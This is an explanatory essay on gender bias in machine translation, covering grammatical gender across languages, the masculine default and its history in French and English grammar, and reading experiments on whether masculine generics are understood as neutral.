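# Gender Bias in Machine Translation: Grammatical Gender, Masculine Defaults and Responsibility for Correction

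## How languages mark gender and what translation must add

Gender bias in machine translation is the tendency of translation systems to assign people a gender on grounds other than what the original text states. The systems mostly use masculine forms, but sometimes they follow stereotypes about jobs, making an engineer a man and a nurse a woman. In 2014 the historian of science Londa Schiebinger reported that a commercial system had used masculine pronouns for her when translating one of her interviews. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* that the text contained several feminine mentions of her. When Schiebinger raised the problem with Google and several language-processing experts, they listened for about 20 minutes and answered, "We can fix that!" Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on the subject in *A decade of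 gender bias in machine translation* and concluded that no simple technical fix exists.

Finnish has a single pronoun, *hän*, where English has "he" and "she". In February 2025 the same reviewers gave two widely used services, DeepL and Google Translate, the Finnish sentences *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja*. The output was "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Nothing in the Finnish identifies either person as a man or a woman. English grammar requires a pronoun, such as "he", "she" or singular "they", so the translation needs a decision that the Finnish author never made, but the grammar does not require "he" for the doctor.

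Spanish nouns often mark gender where English nouns do not. "The professor helped the kid" does not specify either person's gender, but a Spanish translator must choose between *profesor* and *profesora*, and between *niño* and *niña*, so the sentence has four possible translations. There are nine if one counts *profesore* and *niñe*, newer forms that some speakers use to avoid both masculine and feminine. Translations usually use the masculine. How much of this comes from grammar, from the unequal society that texts record, and from the translation systems themselves directly affects who should correct it.

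### Grammatical gender and agreement

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words in the sentence must match. Linguists call this matching "agreement", and Greville Corbett treats it as the defining test of gender in *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures*. In Russian, the verb in "the magazine lay on the table" is *ležal*. It becomes *ležala* if the subject is a book and *ležalo* if it is a letter. The tense and number stay the same, so the change comes only from the noun's class. Nouns that take the same set of forms belong to the same gender.

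A noun's grammatical gender depends on how other words change to match it, not on its own ending. Russian *djadja*, "uncle", ends in *-a* like the feminine *kniga*, "book", but is masculine because it takes masculine verb forms. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has separate words for a boy, *tádà*, and a girl, *férò*, but no grammatical gender, because no other word changes to match them.

By this test, 112 of the roughly 256 languages in Corbett's sample have grammatical gender. (The total is approximate because the chapter's text gives 144 languages without gender and its table gives 145.) Fifty of the 112 have two genders, 26 have three, 12 have four and 24 have five or more.

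Gender in this sense need not concern men and women. Corbett's companion chapter on the basis of gender systems counts 84 languages with a system based on sex, or three quarters of those with gender, according to *Gender and Noun Class Typology* from Linglib, an online library that restates the atlas chapters in machine-readable form. Grammaticon's *Sex-based and non-sex-based gender systems* reproduces a passage in which Corbett says the other systems are based on some notion of animacy. Swahili, for instance, has noun classes for people, plants and tools. A translator into Swahili must make many words agree with the noun's class, but the classes do not distinguish women from men.

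The forced choice between masculine and feminine arises in about a third of the languages in Corbett's sample. That share probably understates how often translators face the choice, because the sample counts languages rather than speakers, and the third includes widely spoken languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

### The gender of the moon and the gender of a person

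The words for "moon" and "table" are masculine in German (*der Mond*, *der Tisch*) and feminine in French (*la lune*, *la table*). This is formal gender, in which the class is arbitrary for most objects, or at least carries no information about them. A translator therefore needs only a dictionary to put "the moon" into French.

Nouns for people, by contrast, mostly take their gender from the person. French uses *l'enseignant* for a male teacher and *l'enseignante* for a female one, so a translator has to know the teacher's gender to choose between them. If the source text does not indicate it, the translator cannot work it out from knowledge of French.

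A noun's grammatical gender sometimes conflicts with the gender of the person it refers to. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of German *das Mädchen*, "the girl", which is neuter. Words close to the noun tend to be neuter too, while a pronoun in the next sentence may switch to *sie*, "she". French *la personne*, "the person", is feminine even when the person is a man. These are exceptions, but nouns like *personne* have some practical use because their gender is the same for everyone, so a writer can refer to someone without stating whether that person is a woman or a man.

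Formal gender can matter too, in poetry, painting and advertising. The Russian painter Repin was puzzled that German artists showed Sin as a woman; the word is feminine in German and masculine in Russian. When the petrol company Esso brought its German slogan about putting a tiger in the tank to Italy, it changed the tiger to a leopard, because *la tigre* is feminine and *il leopardo* is masculine. But a mistake over an object's gender is usually just a grammatical error, and research on gender bias in translation concerns people.

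### Three types of language

Linguists commonly sort languages into three types by how much gender a speaker has to express when talking about people. In a genderless language, such as Finnish or Turkish, pronouns don't distinguish women from men, and the only nouns that do are words like "sister" and "brother". A notional gender language, such as English or Danish, also marks gender in its pronouns and has a few paired nouns like "actor" and "actress". In a grammatical gender language, such as Spanish or Arabic, every noun has a gender, and articles, adjectives or verbs agree with it. Savoldi and colleagues, in their 2021 review, compare one sentence across all three types.

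| Type | Language | About a woman | About a man | Words that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genderless | Turkish | O iyi bir arkadaş | O iyi bir arkadaş | None |
| Notional gender | English | She is a good friend | He is a good friend | One of five |
| Grammatical gender | Spanish | Ella es una buena amiga | Él es un buen amigo | Four of five |

In the Spanish sentence, only the verb *es* stays the same when the gender changes. A translator of the Turkish sentence must choose a gender for one word in English and for four in Spanish. Because the four Spanish words must agree, the translator still makes only one decision about one person.

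Labels for the middle type vary. Psychologists often write "natural gender language", as does *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?*, while the 2021 review uses "notional" because "natural" suggests biological sex. Corbett counts English among the languages with a gender system because of its pronouns alone, and calls it typologically unusual for that reason. Languages also don't divide cleanly into three types. Gygax and colleagues use five groups, and put Basque among the genderless languages with a few traces of gender. Basque has no "he" or "she", but it has *maisu* for a male schoolteacher and *andereño* for a female one.

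Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) give a rough measure of how much the types differ in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*. They built two test sets for translation to and from Basque, one of them from a standard collection of 1,012 sentences that exists in about 200 languages. In that collection, they found gendered references to people in 155 of the English sentences and 363 of the Spanish ones, although the content was the same. About 60% of those 363 Spanish sentences contained a masculine that was not specific to men, which linguists call the masculine generic.

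### What a translator has to supply

Jakobson wrote in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959) that languages differ in what they "must convey", not in what they "may convey". Any language can express any fact, with added words if necessary, but each grammar requires speakers to state certain facts, which differ from language to language.

To translate Jakobson's example "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator must know whether the hiring was completed, because the verb has different forms for that, and whether the worker was a man or a woman, because the noun also varies by gender. An English speaker might find the question about the worker's gender irrelevant or indiscreet, but the translator cannot write the Russian sentence without answering it. Russian also drops distinctions that English requires, such as "a worker" versus "the worker". A sentence translated back and forth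 several times without surrounding text could therefore lose all its original content.

It is therefore harder to translate into a language that makes a grammatical distinction the source lacks than into one that lacks a distinction the source makes. In the easier case, the translator can add a word, as English does with "two brothers" for the old Russian dual, a form that meant exactly two. But to put "She has brothers" into a language with separate forms for two and for more than two, the translator must either guess or write something like "She has either two or more than two brothers". Jakobson allows the second option. This matters for gender because grammar requires the translator to deal with the missing information somehow, but not to guess it, though the alternative may be clumsy.

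Translating into a language that marks gender less is easier, but it can still change the emphasis on gender or lose the information. Nissen, in *Aspects of translating gender* (2002), discusses a poem by the Mexican writer Rosario Castellanos in which the speaker boasts of being *culta* and *viajada*, cultured and well-travelled. The feminine endings show in passing that the speaker is a woman. The published English version has "a cultured and well-traveled woman", and Nissen thinks the added noun makes her gender more prominent than it was in Spanish. If the translator adds nothing, the information is lost. When Murillo and colleagues translated an English test set into Basque, several sentences that differed only in "he" and "she" became identical, and the team had to delete the duplicates.

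Human translators face the same forced choice as machines. In Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, a dinner guest praises the meal with the words "Same cook I suppose, Maxim?" The novel never mentions the cook again, so readers cannot find out whether the cook is a man or a woman. Nissen reports that the French, German and Portuguese translations make the cook a woman (*cuisinière*, *Köchin*, *cozinheira*), while the Italian and Spanish translations use the masculine (*cuoco*, *cocinero*).

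A second case in Nissen's article suggests that the choice of gender did not come from the language itself. A character in Bernard Shaw's *Back to Methuselah* mentions "one of my secretaries", again with no clue to gender. The French, German and Italian translations use the masculine, and the Spanish and Portuguese use the feminine. French and German therefore have a female cook and a masculine secretary, while Spanish has a masculine cook and a feminine secretary. Translations into the same language can also differ. A 1984 romance novel mentions a caterer and "his staff"; the edition for Spain has *empleadas*, female employees, and the edition for Mexico has *empleados*, which can mean men or a mixed group. The "fair friend" in Shakespeare's sonnet 104 became a woman in an 1867 German translation and a man in another from 1873.

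Nissen explains these choices by social gender, meaning that speakers class a job title as generally male or generally female according to the society they know. These associations change over time; in the nineteenth century, "secretary" suggested a man. Nissen leaves open whether the translators of *Rebecca* relied on what they knew of English manor houses or on what was usual in their own countries. The evidence is anecdotal, drawn from two novels, a play and a sonnet, and does not show how often human translators choose the masculine. But it is enough to establish that translators have a choice and that competent translators choose differently.

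Translators of books can use information from outside the sentence. The French translator of *Naked Came the Stranger* had to decide whether the stranger was a man or a woman, and could consult the cover photograph, which showed a girl. A translator can also read the rest of the book or ask the author. Jakobson remarked that the richer the context of a message, the less information is lost.

### How machine translation arrives at a gender

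A machine translation system usually has only the text a user pastes in, often a single sentence, and what it learned from other texts. Three kinds of system have dominated in turn since the early 2010s.

Statistical systems learn from parallel texts, which are large collections of sentences paired with their translations. The software counts how often a phrase in one language lines up with a phrase in the other. It then builds a new translation from phrases that matched often and that commonly follow one another in the target language.

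Neural systems learn from the same sort of paired text but keep no list of phrases. The network's encoder converts the source sentence into numbers. Its decoder then writes the translation step by step, each time computing a probability for every word or fragment that could come next. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probabilities to the human translations in the collection. In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, Vanmassenhove (2024) described Google Translate and DeepL as systems of this kind.

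A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose text system that can translate, among other tasks. It learns by predicting what comes next in text, most of which is not paired with a translation. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, so a user can ask it for a translation. The GPT models that Vanmassenhove discusses have a decoder and no separate encoder, but they too produce their output one piece at a time, basing each piece partly on the source sentence.

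All three learn from existing text and produce output that is likely given that text, which matters more for gender than their differences do. Vanmassenhove lists four acceptable French translations of the English word "teacher", namely *enseignant*, *enseignante*, the double form *enseignant-e*, and the neutral *le personnel enseignant*, "the teaching staff". When the source text does not indicate which to use, a neural system will give the one that is most probable based on its training data, so a user can expect *enseignant* if that was the most common form. The method used to turn probabilities into a single sentence also has its own effects.

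The same reliance on likelihood can also override information in the source. Vanmassenhove gave Google Translate the sentence "my husband is a kindergarten teacher", and the Dutch output called the husband a *kleuterjuf*, a word for a female teacher. That translation is clearly wrong, but using the masculine *enseignant* for a teacher whose gender the source doesn't specify is not an error in the same sense, because any of the possible forms could be right.

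*ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translation data, says that an ambiguous English source forces the model to "make a choice", and that this choice exposes its bias. The reasoning is sound up to a point. If the source doesn't specify gender, the gender in the output must come from somewhere else. It may come from a stereotype in the training texts or from the way the system works. But it may also reflect what a careful Spanish or French writer would have done, because grammars of those languages prescribe the masculine when the gender is unknown.

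## The masculine as the grammatical default

Scholars disagree about what the French and Spanish rule of using the masculine for people of unknown gender means. Many linguists treat it as a technical fact about word classes that has little to do with men. Critics see a social ranking in it, because some grammarians defended the rule by claiming that males were superior. The dispute matters for translation because a system can follow the grammar rules exactly and still produce mostly masculine forms.

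### Three uses of the default

A grammatical default is the form a grammar uses when nothing in the sentence fixes the gender. In French and Spanish, the masculine is the default in three situations, which people arguing about the rule often fail to distinguish.

Some sentences have no noun for an adjective to agree with, yet the adjective still needs a gender. An and Abeillé (2021), in *Closest conjunct agreement with attributive adjectives*, give the French example *Bien dormir est important*, "Sleeping well is important". The subject is a verb, which has no gender, and the adjective takes the masculine form *important* instead of the feminine *importante*. The pronoun in *Il pleut*, "It is raining", is also masculine. These sentences do not refer to a person, so the masculine excludes no one.

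When an adjective describes nouns of different genders, it can show only one of them. In Spanish, *El hijo y la hija son buenos*, "The son and the daughter are good", uses the masculine plural *buenos*. Linguists call a rule for settling such conflicts a resolution rule. It applies to things as well as people. Proust wrote of *un savoir et une adresse merveilleux*, "a marvellous knowledge and skill", with a masculine adjective for a masculine and a feminine noun. When the rule is applied to people, a group of nine women and one man gets the same form as a group of ten men.

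French also uses the masculine for a single person of unknown gender. Grinshpun (2021), in *La « masculinisation » du français a-t-elle eu lieu ?*, gives the example *On cherche quelqu'un pour un poste de gardien*, "We are looking for someone for a job as a caretaker". *Gardien* is masculine, although a woman could apply. A translator is in the same situation when translating "teacher" into French without knowing the teacher's gender.

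Languages with three genders show that these uses are separate. An and Abeillé note that such languages usually use the neuter where no noun supplies a gender and the masculine for a mixed group. In Ancient Greek, according to a reference grammar that Grinshpun quotes, an adjective describing men and women together was masculine, while one describing things of different genders was neuter. French has no neuter, so the masculine covers everything and the three uses look like one rule. But we can't infer from the harmless masculine in *Il pleut* that the masculine is harmless in *gardien*.

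A default also has to be the same for every occupation, since it depends only on missing information about gender. A masculine default could explain why a Spanish translation of a Finnish sentence makes a doctor masculine, but not why it makes a nurse feminine in the next sentence, where the same information is missing.

### The claim that the masculine is unmarked

Linguists who defend the default usually say that the masculine is the unmarked form. Jakobson applied this idea to word meanings in 1932, as *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* (Haspelmath, 2006) recounts. Russian has two words for a donkey, *osël* and *oslica*, the second of which means a female donkey. Jakobson argued that *osël* carries no information about sex, so Russian speakers can use it for donkeys in general. It means a male donkey only in some contexts, for example when someone asks whether an animal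 is an *oslica* and is told that it is an *osël*.

The linguist Eugenio Coseriu, whom Grinshpun quotes, applied the same analysis to nouns for people. French *étudiante* refers only to a female student. *Étudiant* can refer to male students or to students in general, and this is even more true of its plural, *étudiants*.

The Real Academia Española, which publishes the standard grammar and dictionary of Spanish, holds that the masculine is the unmarked gender, so *los ciudadanos* ("the citizens") already includes women. It therefore considers doubling, as in *los ciudadanos y las ciudadanas*, unnecessary unless the difference between the sexes matters in the context.

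Klein (2021), in *Pour un langage inclusif sans mise en cause de l’histoire*, gives an example in which the general meaning of the masculine is useful. *Elle passe pour le meilleur écrivain de sa génération* means that people consider her the best writer of her generation, among both women and men. With a feminine noun, it would mean that they consider her the best of the women writers. Klein concludes that the masculine is the less privileged gender, because it has no form that refers only to men. A critic could draw the opposite conclusion from the same example, because the writer has to call a woman by a masculine noun to rank her against everybody.

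In 1966 the linguist Joseph Greenberg extended the idea beyond meaning. He observed that the unmarked member of a pair tends to be shorter and more frequent in texts, has at least as many distinct forms, and often stands in for the other member where the contrast disappears. The singular behaves this way next to the plural, and the present tense next to the future. Greenberg counted the masculine *buenos* in the sentence about the son and daughter as another example. The comparison gives the linguistic defence much of its force, because people don't think of the singular as ranking above the plural.

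### Problems with "unmarked"

Haspelmath found that linguists had used "marked" and "unmarked" in twelve senses, and argued that the field should stop using both words. Several of these senses are relevant to gender. A word may count as unmarked because it has the wider meaning, because it lacks an extra ending, because it is common in texts, because the thing it names is common in the world, or because it fits into more contexts.

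A form can be unmarked in one sense and marked in another. Greenberg noticed this with the neuter in Indo-European languages. It has the fewest distinct forms, which would make it the most marked gender, but it also stands in where the contrast between genders disappears, which would make it unmarked. Corbett studied resolution rules in many languages and concluded that markedness was not relevant to these rules.

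Haspelmath prefers a simpler explanation for most of the patterns Greenberg described, which is frequency of use. People shorten expressions they use often and add a suffix or word for cases they mention rarely. English has "priest" and "priestess" in a profession dominated by men, but "nurse" and "male nurse" in one dominated by women. On farms, where cows outnumber bulls, "cow" is the more common word and can loosely refer to both sexes.

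This explanation doesn't require any ranking of the sexes, but it still depends on society. Haspelmath says that "poet" is more frequent than "poetess" because more men than women get recognition for their poetry. If that is also why "poet" became the general word, its unmarked status partly reflects a social asymmetry. However, how often people mention something depends only loosely on how common it is. Haspelmath points out that "beetle" is a much rarer word than "dog", although the world has far more beetles.

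Frequency also fails to explain the disputed uses. Languages differ in which gender they use when the contrast disappears, so Haspelmath accepts that this choice doesn't follow from frequency. Calling the masculine "unmarked" in a mixed group therefore describes what French and Spanish do but doesn't explain why.

The description is also too general. Haspelmath tested pairs of words to see when the first can stand for the second, and the results varied by pair.

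| Pair | For one particular female | For any member of the kind, not yet identified | In the plural, for a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| English *lion* / *lioness* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German *Arzt* / *Ärztin* (doctor) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish *padre* / *madre* (father / mother) | No | No | Yes (*padres*, "parents") |
| English *king* / *queen* | No | No | No |

Someone who says "I saw a lion" may have seen a lioness. Haspelmath judges that a German speaker who says *Ich sah einen Arzt*, "I saw a doctor", cannot then add that the doctor was an *Ärztin*, a female doctor. But the plural *Ärzte* can include women, and someone looking for an *Arzt* may be satisfied with an *Ärztin*. These are linguists' judgements about what sounds acceptable, and Haspelmath reports a fair amount of variation among English speakers.

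A word's meaning can narrow over time. "America" originally meant the whole continent, but English speakers used it mainly for the part settled from England. Listeners came to expect that meaning, and in English the word now refers to the United States. Haspelmath thinks that pairs with *-ess*, such as "prince" and "princess", developed similarly. The suffix may once have worked like the adjective "female", leaving the shorter word open to both sexes, but "prince" now refers only to a man.

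The German case matters for translation because many translated sentences are about a particular person. The masculine is most plausible as a general form when no particular person is meant, as with Coseriu's students in general or Grinshpun's future caretaker. But "The doctor phoned me yesterday" is about one individual. If Haspelmath's judgement about *Arzt* is right, a German translation with *der Arzt* presents that individual as a man, and calling the masculine unmarked does not justify doing so.

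### The argument that the default encodes rank

Critics of the default make a historical argument as well as a complaint about meaning. It has five premises:

1. The grammar uses the masculine, and never the feminine, for mixed groups and for people of unknown gender.
2. Speakers had other workable forms, so nothing in the language compelled this choice.
3. Influential grammarians preferred the masculine because they ranked men above women.
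4. Their preference established the rule, or at least drove out the alternatives.
5. The rule still conveys that ranking to the people who learn it.

The conclusion is that the masculine default encodes the higher rank of men. Centre Hubertine Auclert, a French organisation for equality between women and men, takes this view in a teaching sheet that describes grammar as bearing the imprint of male domination. Experiments on readers provide evidence about the last premise. The other premises depend on the history of each language, which differs between French and English.

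### French and the nobler gender

In 1647 Vaugelas, the best-known commentator on correct French of that century, discussed the phrase *le cœur et la bouche ouverte*, "heart and mouth open". *Ouverte* is feminine singular and agrees only with the nearer noun, *bouche*. Vaugelas held that grammar called for the masculine plural *ouverts*, because the masculine was the nobler gender and had to prevail whenever the two genders appeared together.

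In 1675 another commentator, Bouhours, applied the same reasoning to people. Centre Hubertine Auclert quotes his advice to use *ils*, the masculine "they", for a group of both sexes, because the nobler gender must win. In 1767 the grammarian Beauzée wrote that the masculine was nobler "because of the superiority of the male over the female".

It is much less certain whether these men changed the language. Viennot (2023) argues in *Les accords égalitaires* that they set out to. Vaugelas had allowed *ouverte* as an exception, partly because *ouverts* sounded wrong, but he said the deciding reason was that people ordinarily spoke that way. Viennot says that later grammarians repeated the rule and decided to change the usage.

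In older French usage, an adjective describing several nouns could agree with the nearest one instead of defaulting to the masculine. In a play of 1691, Racine wrote *un courage et une foi nouvelle*, "new courage and faith", with a feminine adjective for both nouns. In her 1791 declaration of the rights of woman, Olympe de Gouges wrote *toutes les citoyennes et citoyens*, with a feminine "all" for citizens of both sexes.

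But the masculine was common long before Vaugelas. Klein reports counts by the linguist Marie-Louise Moreau from French texts of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. When an adjective applied to nouns of different genders, it was masculine in 54.7% of cases inside the noun phrase and in 76.3% of cases after the verb *être*, "to be". Klein and Grinshpun conclude that the grammarians endorsed an existing majority habit.

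The figures support that conclusion better for adjectives after *être* than for those inside the noun phrase, almost half of which were feminine. Klein also doesn't separate out phrases in which the nearest noun was masculine. Both rules give a masculine adjective in those phrases, so the adjective doesn't show which rule the writer followed.

Using the masculine for mixed groups of people is older than French. In a Latin comedy by Terence, a young man speaks of his father and mother as *mortui*, "dead", in the masculine plural. Latin writers also used nearest-noun agreement, but Grinshpun cites a study of Latin and Greek by Philippe Cibois that found it with things and not with people. Latin also helps to explain why French uses the masculine in *Il pleut*. Klein says that as spoken Latin became French, the neuter disappeared and the masculine took over its functions.

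Klein doubts that early grammarians had the reach to change how people spoke. The first grammar of French appeared in 1530 and was written in English for English learners. Most people in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could barely read and spoke dialects far from the French of the court. As late as 1753, d'Alembert complained that schools spent years on Latin and left pupils ignorant of their own language.

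Grammarians did not eliminate agreement with the nearest noun from French. An and Abeillé searched FrWaC, a collection of 1.6 billion words of French from the web, and checked samples by hand. They kept 290 phrases with an adjective before two plural nouns of different genders and 370 with the adjective after them. When the nearest noun was feminine, writers used the masculine in 5% of cases if the adjective came first, but in 55% if it came last. A sentence in *Le Monde* in 1976 has both patterns: *De nombreuses décisions et échanges avaient été reportés*, "Many decisions and discussions had been postponed". *Nombreuses* agrees with the feminine noun beside it, while *reportés* is masculine to agree with the two nouns together.

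In *L'accord de proximité en genre*, Abeillé, An and Hu (2022) traced feminine agreement with the nearest noun through French texts since 1550 and found that it had persisted for articles and similar words. Yet many grammar books describe the masculine as the only correct form for a pair of nouns of different genders.

An and Abeillé found that writers are more likely to make a word agree with the nearer of two preceding nouns when the nouns refer to things than when they refer to people. They suggest this may be because a masculine plural can already refer to a mixed group of people, or because the official rule has more influence when writers are describing people. The first explanation would support the linguists' account of the masculine, and the second would support the critics' account, but the corpus data don't show which is correct.

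### English and the pronoun "he"

In English the dispute is about a pronoun. Paterson illustrates it with the sentence "The driver behind me kept flashing ___ headlights". The speaker probably doesn't know whether the driver was a man or a woman, but still has to choose a pronoun. From the eighteenth century onwards, grammarians prescribed which one to use.

Bodine, in *Androcentrism in prescriptive grammar* (1975), shows that singular "they" was widespread and accepted before prescriptive grammarians attacked it and promoted "he" in its place. Bodine argues that their motives were social.

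Part of the case against generic "he" is that preferring it to singular "they" applies agreement rules inconsistently. "They" mismatches in number when it refers to one person, and "he" mismatches in gender when it refers to a woman. Grammarians who object only to the first mismatch are making a choice that English grammar does not require.

Bodine found the same inconsistency in law. An 1850 Act of the British Parliament provided that masculine words in statutes would include females, and that the singular would include the plural and the plural the singular. hellog (2014), a blog on the history of English, reproduces Bodine's two objections to the Act and to two rules in an eighteenth-century grammar by Kirby. The first is that the singular and plural can each include the other, but the feminine cannot include the masculine. The second is that if a plural word can include the singular,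 "they" must already include "he" and "she", so the law did not need a masculine pronoun.

Parliament's declared purpose was to shorten statutes. That explains why the Act uses one pronoun instead of "he or she", but not why the pronoun is "he".

The English history supports the critics better than the French one does. Singular "they" was in general use when the grammarians targeted it, and they could not defend "he" as an inheritance from Latin. They only partly succeeded, since English speakers never stopped using singular "they". The grammatical default is therefore a weaker justification for a system that translates a Finnish sentence with "he" than for one that writes *enseignant* in French.

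### Older and more distant languages

One reconstruction of early Indo-European suggests a different origin for the masculine default. Hittite, one of the earliest recorded languages of the family, has a gender used broadly for animate beings and a neuter, but no separate feminine. Many historical linguists infer that the parent language had the same two classes. On this view, the feminine developed later, and what remained of the animate class became the masculine, which could therefore refer to both sexes from the start, as *osël* does for donkeys.

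If this is right, nobody chose the masculine over the feminine for the general role, because that role existed before the feminine did. But the reconstruction doesn't explain why the language developed a special class that came to include females and not one for males, or why later speakers kept the old pattern for thousands of years after the feminine had become a full gender with its own forms.

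Haspelmath cites Jarawara, a language of the Brazilian Amazon whose speakers use the feminine for someone of unknown sex. This counterexample rules out the idea that human languages naturally treat the masculine as general. It also shows that Vaugelas was wrong to think his reason for preferring the masculine was common to all languages.

The feminine default in Jarawara is also a problem for anyone who infers social rank directly from grammar. By that reasoning, Jarawara women should outrank men or at least be their equals, but a rule of agreement is not evidence of either. Grinshpun similarly argues that even if Latin and Greek had used nearest-noun agreement more than French does, that would not show that Roman or Greek society was less patriarchal than France.

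The same caution applies to languages with a masculine default. A single counterexample cannot show that women's position in a society is unrelated to its grammar, because a tendency could still exist. To test for one, researchers would need a large sample of languages with masculine and feminine defaults, and independent measures of women's position in each society.

### Hofstadter's parody

The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985), in *A Person Paper on Purity in Language*, tested the linguistic defence by moving it from gender to race. The essay parodies William Safire, a newspaper columnist who opposed nonsexist language. It is set in an imaginary America where English uses "white" the way real English used "man". The person who runs a meeting is a "chairwhite". The pronoun "whe" refers to white people and to anyone whose race is unknown, while "ble" refers to black people.

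The narrator dismisses reformers who want to say "person" instead, using arguments already familiar from the debate about "man" and "he". The narrator claims that context makes it obvious when "white" includes everyone, and that this inclusive use has no racial connotations. The narrator also objects that "whe or ble" is clumsy, that singular "they" is ungrammatical, and that replacing "white" everywhere would lead to nonsense such as "Snow Person and the Seven Dwarfs". In a postscript, Hofstadter says that the essay uses something its readers find shocking to show them that something they usually overlook is shocking too.

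The parody works best against the claim that a form is harmless because it is unmarked. In the imaginary language, "white" is unmarked by Jakobson's definition because it can mean either everyone or white people as opposed to black people, while "black" can only mean black people. Most readers still find the language insulting. Being unmarked is therefore not enough to make a word harmless, and a defender of the masculine default has to identify some other difference between it and "white".

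French and Spanish divide all their nouns by gender, including those for tables and moons, whereas the language in the parody does not divide nouns for objects by race. Most uses of the masculine in French and Spanish have nothing to do with men. Grinshpun objects to Viennot on roughly this ground, saying that "masculine" in grammar is a technical term that people confuse with male sex. The objection is strongest for *Il pleut*, which describes nobody, and weaker for *gardien* or *étudiants*, because nouns for people mostly follow the person's gender.

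Hofstadter was satirizing English, which has hardly any grammatical gender outside its pronouns, so the comparison is closer there than in French. Even in English, the parody depends on readers hearing a ranking of white over black in the words, which they supply from their own knowledge of racism. A reader who doubts that "he" conveys a ranking of men over women could accept the parody as a fair picture of a racist language and still deny that it resembles English.

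### Origin, justification and present function

In French, the rule's origin is fairly easy to separate from its justification. Terence used a masculine form for a father and mother together about 1,800 years before Vaugelas gave a reason for the practice, so that reason cannot have produced it. The practice may still have begun in bias, since Roman society also ranked men above women, but the surviving texts don't show why speakers adopted it. In English, grammarians promoted "he" over the already established singular "they", so the motives Bodine ascribes to them apply to the rule's origin as well as its defence.

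The rule's justification and its present function are harder to separate, because children may learn the justification through the rule's wording. Grinshpun points out that current French textbooks state the rule in technical terms, with the adjective taking the masculine plural if at least one of the nouns is masculine. Pupils who learn this version aren't taught that the masculine is nobler. But French speakers also know the rule as *le masculin l'emporte sur le féminin*, "the masculine prevails over the feminine", which Kalinowska calls a school formula and which the French media have debated for years. "Prevails" is close to Vaugelas's wording, and a child could easily take it as a statement about boys and girls.

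Klein replies that if grammar controlled thought so tightly, the first feminists could never have developed their ideas in such a language. This is a good answer to the claim that grammar determines what people can think, but it doesn't address the weaker claim that a masculine noun makes readers more likely to picture a man.

For a translator, how readers understand a masculine form matters more than how it became the default. If German readers take *Arzt* to mean a man, they will misunderstand a translation that uses it for a woman doctor, even if its generic use did not begin with a belief that men rank above women. Beauzée's views on male superiority do not make the translation wrong if readers take the word to mean a doctor of either sex.

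## Whether readers take masculine generics as neutral

If readers take the French masculine *voisins* ("neighbours") as neutral when it refers to a mixed group, they should accept a woman as one of the neighbours as often and as quickly as a man. Psychologists began testing predictions like this in the 1970s, first with English "he" and later with nouns in languages such as French and German. In most of these experiments, readers accepted men more readily than women. The size of the difference depends on the language, the wording and the task, and a few experiments found no difference.

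Occupational stereotypes make it harder to test how readers interpret masculine generics. *The masculine form in grammatically gendered languages and its multiple interpretations* (Gygax, Sato and colleagues, 2021) describes an English story in which a father dies in a car accident and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son, saying "he's my son". Most participants struggled to make sense of the story, and only a few realised that the surgeon could be the boy's mother. English grammar doesn't mark "surgeon" as male, so they must have relied on their beliefs about surgeons. A French reader who pictures men when reading *chirurgiens* could be doing the same, so an experiment has to separate the effect of the masculine form from that of the job.

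### Engineers, neighbours and nurses

Pascal Gygax and four colleagues separated the two in *There is no generic masculine in French and German* (2008), which compared readers of French, German and English. Participants read a sentence about a group, such as *Les voisins sortaient de la cafétéria*, "The neighbours were coming out of the cafeteria". They then read a second sentence that mentioned some of the men or some of the women, such as "Because of the cloudy weather, one of the women had an umbrella", and pressed a button to show whether it sensibly continued the first.

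According to Stumm (2025), in *When Voisins Can Be Women and When They Cannot*, the team chose 36 nouns for the French materials from an earlier survey in which people estimated the share of men in various roles. The average estimate was 72% for twelve nouns such as *ingénieurs* (engineers), 52% for twelve such as *voisins*, and 30% for twelve such as *infirmiers* (nurses). All 36 were in the masculine plural. The team also included 36 sentence pairs that did not fit together, so that "yes" was not always the expected answer.

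If only stereotypes matter, readers should favour men among the engineers, women among the nurses and neither among the neighbours. If only the masculine form matters, they should favour men in all three groups. If both matter, the preference for men should be strongest for the engineers and could disappear for the nurses, who are stereotypically women.

The 35 French-speaking participants, students in Fribourg, Switzerland, favoured men in all three groups. In 2019 Stumm repeated the French experiment with 44 students at Aix-Marseille University and got much the same result. The table gives the share of continuations that participants accepted.

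| Masculine plural nouns | Men, 2008 | Women, 2008 | Men, 2019 | Women, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male (engineers) | 83% | 58% | 87% | 57% |
| Neutral (neighbours) | 73% | 56% | 84% | 61% |
| Stereotypically female (nurses) | 77% | 59% | 83% | 58% |

German readers also favoured men regardless of stereotype. English readers followed the stereotypes, and after neutral nouns they accepted men and women about equally. English plural nouns have no grammatical gender, so this comparison suggests that French readers favoured men among the neighbours because of the form *voisins*, not because of the idea of neighbours or the wording of the second sentence.

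The English and French readers were different people and might have held different beliefs. Sato and colleagues avoided this problem by testing French-English bilinguals in both languages, since each person's beliefs about dieticians, for example, presumably stayed the same throughout the experiment. According to a 2021 review by Gygax and colleagues, the participants followed stereotypes when reading English and shifted towards men when reading French, and the shift was larger in those who knew their second language better.

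Still, French readers can understand the masculine as including women, although the male-only meaning comes to mind more easily. They accepted more than half of the continuations about women, even for engineers. If they took the masculine to refer only to men, they should have rejected nearly all of them. "There is no generic masculine" is therefore too strong a conclusion from these figures.

Stumm's participants also took longer to accept a continuation that mentioned women (about 3.4 seconds) than one that mentioned men (3.0 seconds). The difference was about 0.6 seconds for stereotypically male nouns and between 0.3 and 0.4 seconds for the others. So in French, stereotypes added somewhat to the effect of the masculine form, although this showed in response times and not reliably in the share of "yes" answers.

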